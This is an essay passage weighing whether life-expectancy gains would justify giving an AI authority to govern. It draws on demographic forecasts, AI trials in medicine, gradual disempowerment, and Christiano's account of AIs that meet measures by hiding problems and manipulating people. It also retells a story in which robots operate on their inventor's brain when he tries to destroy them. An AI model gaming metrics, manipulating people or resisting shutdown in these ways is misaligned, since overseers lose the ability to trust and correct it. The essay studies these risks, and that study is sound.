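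In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived people, and in Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy had risen more slowly than before in almost all of them. They estimated that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100 this century, unless medicine slows ageing. Similarly, in 2025 José Andrade and colleagues forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live to 100 on average. They found that more than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains among children under five.

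However, predictions of a limit to life expectancy have often been wrong. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest female life expectancy in the world had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, passing one proposed limit after another. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150.

The demographers' evidence and Amodei's prediction conflict less than they appear to, because Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for drugs that slow ageing, and Amodei predicts such drugs. Past death rates show that better treatment of individual diseases will not be enough to make lives much longer, but they can't show whether an AI will invent drugs that slow ageing.

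Testing such a drug is also slow, because its effect on lifespan takes decades to appear. Amodei therefore thinks researchers need biological signs of ageing that remain accurate even when people try to improve them. Without such signs, an AI could develop a drug that makes blood tests look younger but does not delay death. A life expectancy of 150 would be uncertain for a similar reason. The longest confirmed human life is 122 years, so an AI that announced the figure after ten years in office would have no deaths to count at higher ages and would have to estimate those death rates with its own model.

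### What AI has done for death rates so far

The best evidence that AI reduces deaths comes from narrow tasks. In a randomised trial in Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) had an AI read the heart tracings of nearly 16,000 hospital patients. For half the patients, doctors received a warning when the AI rated the risk of death as high. In that half, 3.6 percent died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent in the other half. That is about one death prevented for every 140 patients, although the margin of error almost included no effect.

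Other results are promising but did not measure survival. In 2025, rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to discover, improved lung capacity in a 12-week trial of 71 patients with scarred lungs. The same year, researchers at Waymo reported that its self-driving cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would probably have caused fewer than one over that distance, which makes the study too small to measure a difference in deaths.

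Even perfectly safe cars would have a modest effect on life expectancy. About 12 in 100,000 Americans die on the roads each year, which is close to a 1 percent chance over a lifetime. If each death shortens a life by 38 years, preventing them all would add about four months to life expectancy.

These results are good reasons to use AI more in hospitals and cars, but none of them involved giving an AI authority. The doctors in Taiwan decided what to do about each warning, and a regulator can order a fleet of self-driving cars off the road.

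### From saving lives to governing

Medicine suits an AI because people mostly agree on the aim and can find out fairly soon whether a treatment worked, but much of government consists of choosing between aims. Suppose an AI can predict exactly what a lower speed limit would do in a city of a million people. Each year, it would prevent 50 deaths, saving 2,000 years of life, but add five minutes to everyone's daily travel, a total of about 3,500 years in traffic. Life expectancy would reflect only the years of life saved. The city would still have to decide how many hours in traffic are worth an hour of life, and its people may disagree even when they accept every number.

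A defender could reply that an AI might also be better at predicting what people prefer. That seems plausible, since a language model already predicts Americans' choices between life stories better than other Americans do. But predicting a choice is different from letting someone make it. A daughter may know that her father would choose to stay at home, but he would still have reason to complain if she decided for him without asking.

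Most of the medical progress Amodei describes would not require an AI to run a government, because the AI would act like a very good biologist, inventing methods and directing experiments. Authority would help most where human rules cause delay. Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in about two months instead of nine, and an AI with the power to approve them could have saved lives in those seven months. But people could also shorten the approval process themselves and keep the power to change it back.

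Suppose a country of 50 million people would save 20,000 more lives a year under an AI with permanent authority than under one that only advised. If there were a 1 percent chance that the ruling AI would eventually kill everyone, the expected loss would be 500,000 lives, or 25 years of the gain. At 0.01 percent, it would be 5,000 lives, or three months of the gain. The case for permanent authority therefore depends less on how many lives the AI can save than on how sure people can be of its motives.

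### From competence to benevolence

Saving many lives does little to show that an AI is benevolent, because one that only wants good figures or needs healthy workers would save them too. This evidence becomes weaker as medicine improves. If lengthening life is hard at first, a benevolent AI might have a 0.6 chance of managing it, and one that only wants good figures a 0.3 chance. Success is then twice as likely under the benevolent AI. If later technology makes it easy and the chances rise to 0.99 and 0.95, the ratio falls to 1.04. Success is then almost no evidence of what the AI wants, even though the AI has achieved more.

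Alexander's proposal avoids this problem by requiring people to establish that the AI is aligned before they hand over control. Teslo asks how anyone could establish it. Good results in office can't establish it beforehand, since the AI would need authority to produce them.

Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a stable alternative to letting its AIs take charge, apart from not building superintelligence. If he is right, Altman and Wang reject a handover that their companies have no plan to avoid. That would be a reason to look for a better plan or to stop building, but it would not make the health figures better evidence of benevolence.

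### When a ruler no longer needs healthy people

Countries with low death rates have often been decent places to live, which seems to offer some reassurance. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that links of this kind may not last. Governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AIs do all of this work, that need disappears, and people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power.

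Public health fits the argument that governments look after people they need. When Britain recruited soldiers for the Boer War around 1900, army doctors rejected many volunteers as unfit. An official inquiry followed, and within a few years the government had allowed councils to provide school meals and required medical inspections in schools. A government that fought with machines would have had less reason to feed schoolchildren. The government's need for its people gave them bargaining power, since workers could strike and taxpayers could demand a vote. Low death rates and political rights may have gone together partly because both came from governments' dependence on their people.

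The governments of oil states can live on oil money instead of taxes, so they provide a rough test of how a government treats people whose work it hardly needs. Life expectancy is over 80 in Qatar and about 64 in Equatorial Guinea. Such a government may still keep its people healthy, but it has less reason to, and the result depends more on what its rulers want. The comparison with an AI is imperfect because even oil states need some workers and have to worry about revolt.

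If Kulveit and colleagues are right, good health figures are somewhat better evidence of benevolence, because an indifferent AI that does not need healthy workers has little reason to lengthen people's lives. In the example of the three rulers, if the indifferent ruler's chance of achieving the ten-year rise falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the probability that the AI is benevolent rises from 33 to 40 percent. But the probability that it is only keeping up the figures also rises, from 44 to 53 percent, and such a ruler no longer needs its people for anything except their approval.

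### Guarding people from all harm

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in "What failure looks like" (2019) how a society could lose what it cares about while its measured results improve. AI makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as real safety. At first both improve, and when a measure starts to mislead, people correct it. Eventually the AIs become capable enough to satisfy the measures by hiding problems and manipulating people, and human judgement can no longer keep up.

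Life expectancy should remain a good guide to how well people live for longer than most of the measures in Christiano's examples, because deaths are harder to hide than crimes. It could still become misleading in stages, even if every death is recorded accurately. An AI that cures infections raises life expectancy and improves people's lives. Banning motorcycles also raises it, but annoys some people. Keeping everyone indoors raises it further while making their lives worse.

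Jack Williamson imagined the last stage in his 1947 science fiction story "With Folded Hands". Robots called humanoids come to a small town with instructions "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do all the work and forbid anything dangerous, including driving and sharp kitchen knives. A girl gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. The humanoids drug or operate on people who remain unhappy. When their inventor tries to destroy them, they operate on his brain to make him grateful for them. The main character tells them he is happy so that they will leave him alone.

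Accidents in such a town would be rare, and surveys after the operations would show high satisfaction. The humanoids sincerely try to protect people, rather than seeking power or good statistics, but their idea of what is good for people is too narrow. Although the story is not evidence of how real AIs will behave, it illustrates a gap in the argument for giving an AI authority, because even proof that an AI meant well would not show that people should let it rule.

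### A life expectancy of 2,000 years

The pressure to protect people would grow if an AI abolished ageing. If everyone had a 0.05 percent risk of dying each year at every age, roughly the risk a British adult in their late twenties faces now, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0005, or 2,000 years.

A climb with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death reduces life expectancy by 1.5 days for someone with 40 years left, and by 73 days for someone with 2,000 years left. A planner who counted years of life would judge almost every adventure too dangerous. Quality weights might not change that. If keeping everyone indoors halved the risk of death, life expectancy would double to 4,000 years. At a quality weight of 0.6 for life indoors, that is 2,400 QALYs, compared with 2,000 outside at full health. The planner would keep everyone indoors unless the weight was below 0.5.

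Much longer lives would make it confusing to compare morbidity gaps, the differences between life expectancy and health-adjusted life expectancy. If life expectancy were 2,000 years and people lost only 1 percent of their health on average, a far smaller share than today, the gap would be 20 years, nearly twice the present world figure.

Years of life lost would cause more trouble, because today's reference tables cover lives of about a century. Suppose an analyst extends the table by giving everyone over 110 another two years. If a woman dies in an accident at 200, her death then counts as two years lost, although she could have expected to live another 2,000. A planner using this table would prevent one newborn's death (about 89 years lost) rather than 40 deaths at age 200 (80 years lost).

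Replacing the table with the country's own life expectancy creates a different problem. The figures below are for a country of 10 million people who do not age.

| Yearly risk of death | Deaths per year | Life expectancy | Years lost, own life table | Years lost, fixed at 2,000 per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 20 million |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
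| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 2 million |

If years of life lost are calculated from the country's own life table, the total never changes. Halving the risk of death halves the number of deaths but doubles the years lost to each one, so the country always loses one year per person per year. An AI that cut deaths by 90 percent would appear to have achieved nothing. A fixed table shows the improvement, but somebody has to choose the life expectancy it uses. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year, as the Global Burden of Disease study once did, would limit the loss from any death to about 33 years, only 43 percent more than the discounted loss for someone with 40 years left.

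The figure of 2,000 years would also rest on very little experience. It could come from a single year in which 5,000 of the 10 million people died. If 10,000 died the next year, life expectancy would fall to 1,000 years. If officials failed to record 1,000 of the original 5,000 deaths, it would rise to 2,500. After 20 years at the original death rate, 99 percent of the population would still be alive, and nobody would know whether the low risk could last for centuries.

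A yearly count of deaths also leaves out disasters that have not happened yet. Suppose the ordinary risk of death is 0.05 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 2,000 years, and there is also a 0.1 percent chance each year that the AI will kill everyone it governs. Their real life expectancy is then 1 ÷ 0.0015, or about 667 years. But there is a 98 percent chance that the AI will not kill them in the first 20 years, and in that case the life table will show a life expectancy of 2,000 years throughout that period.
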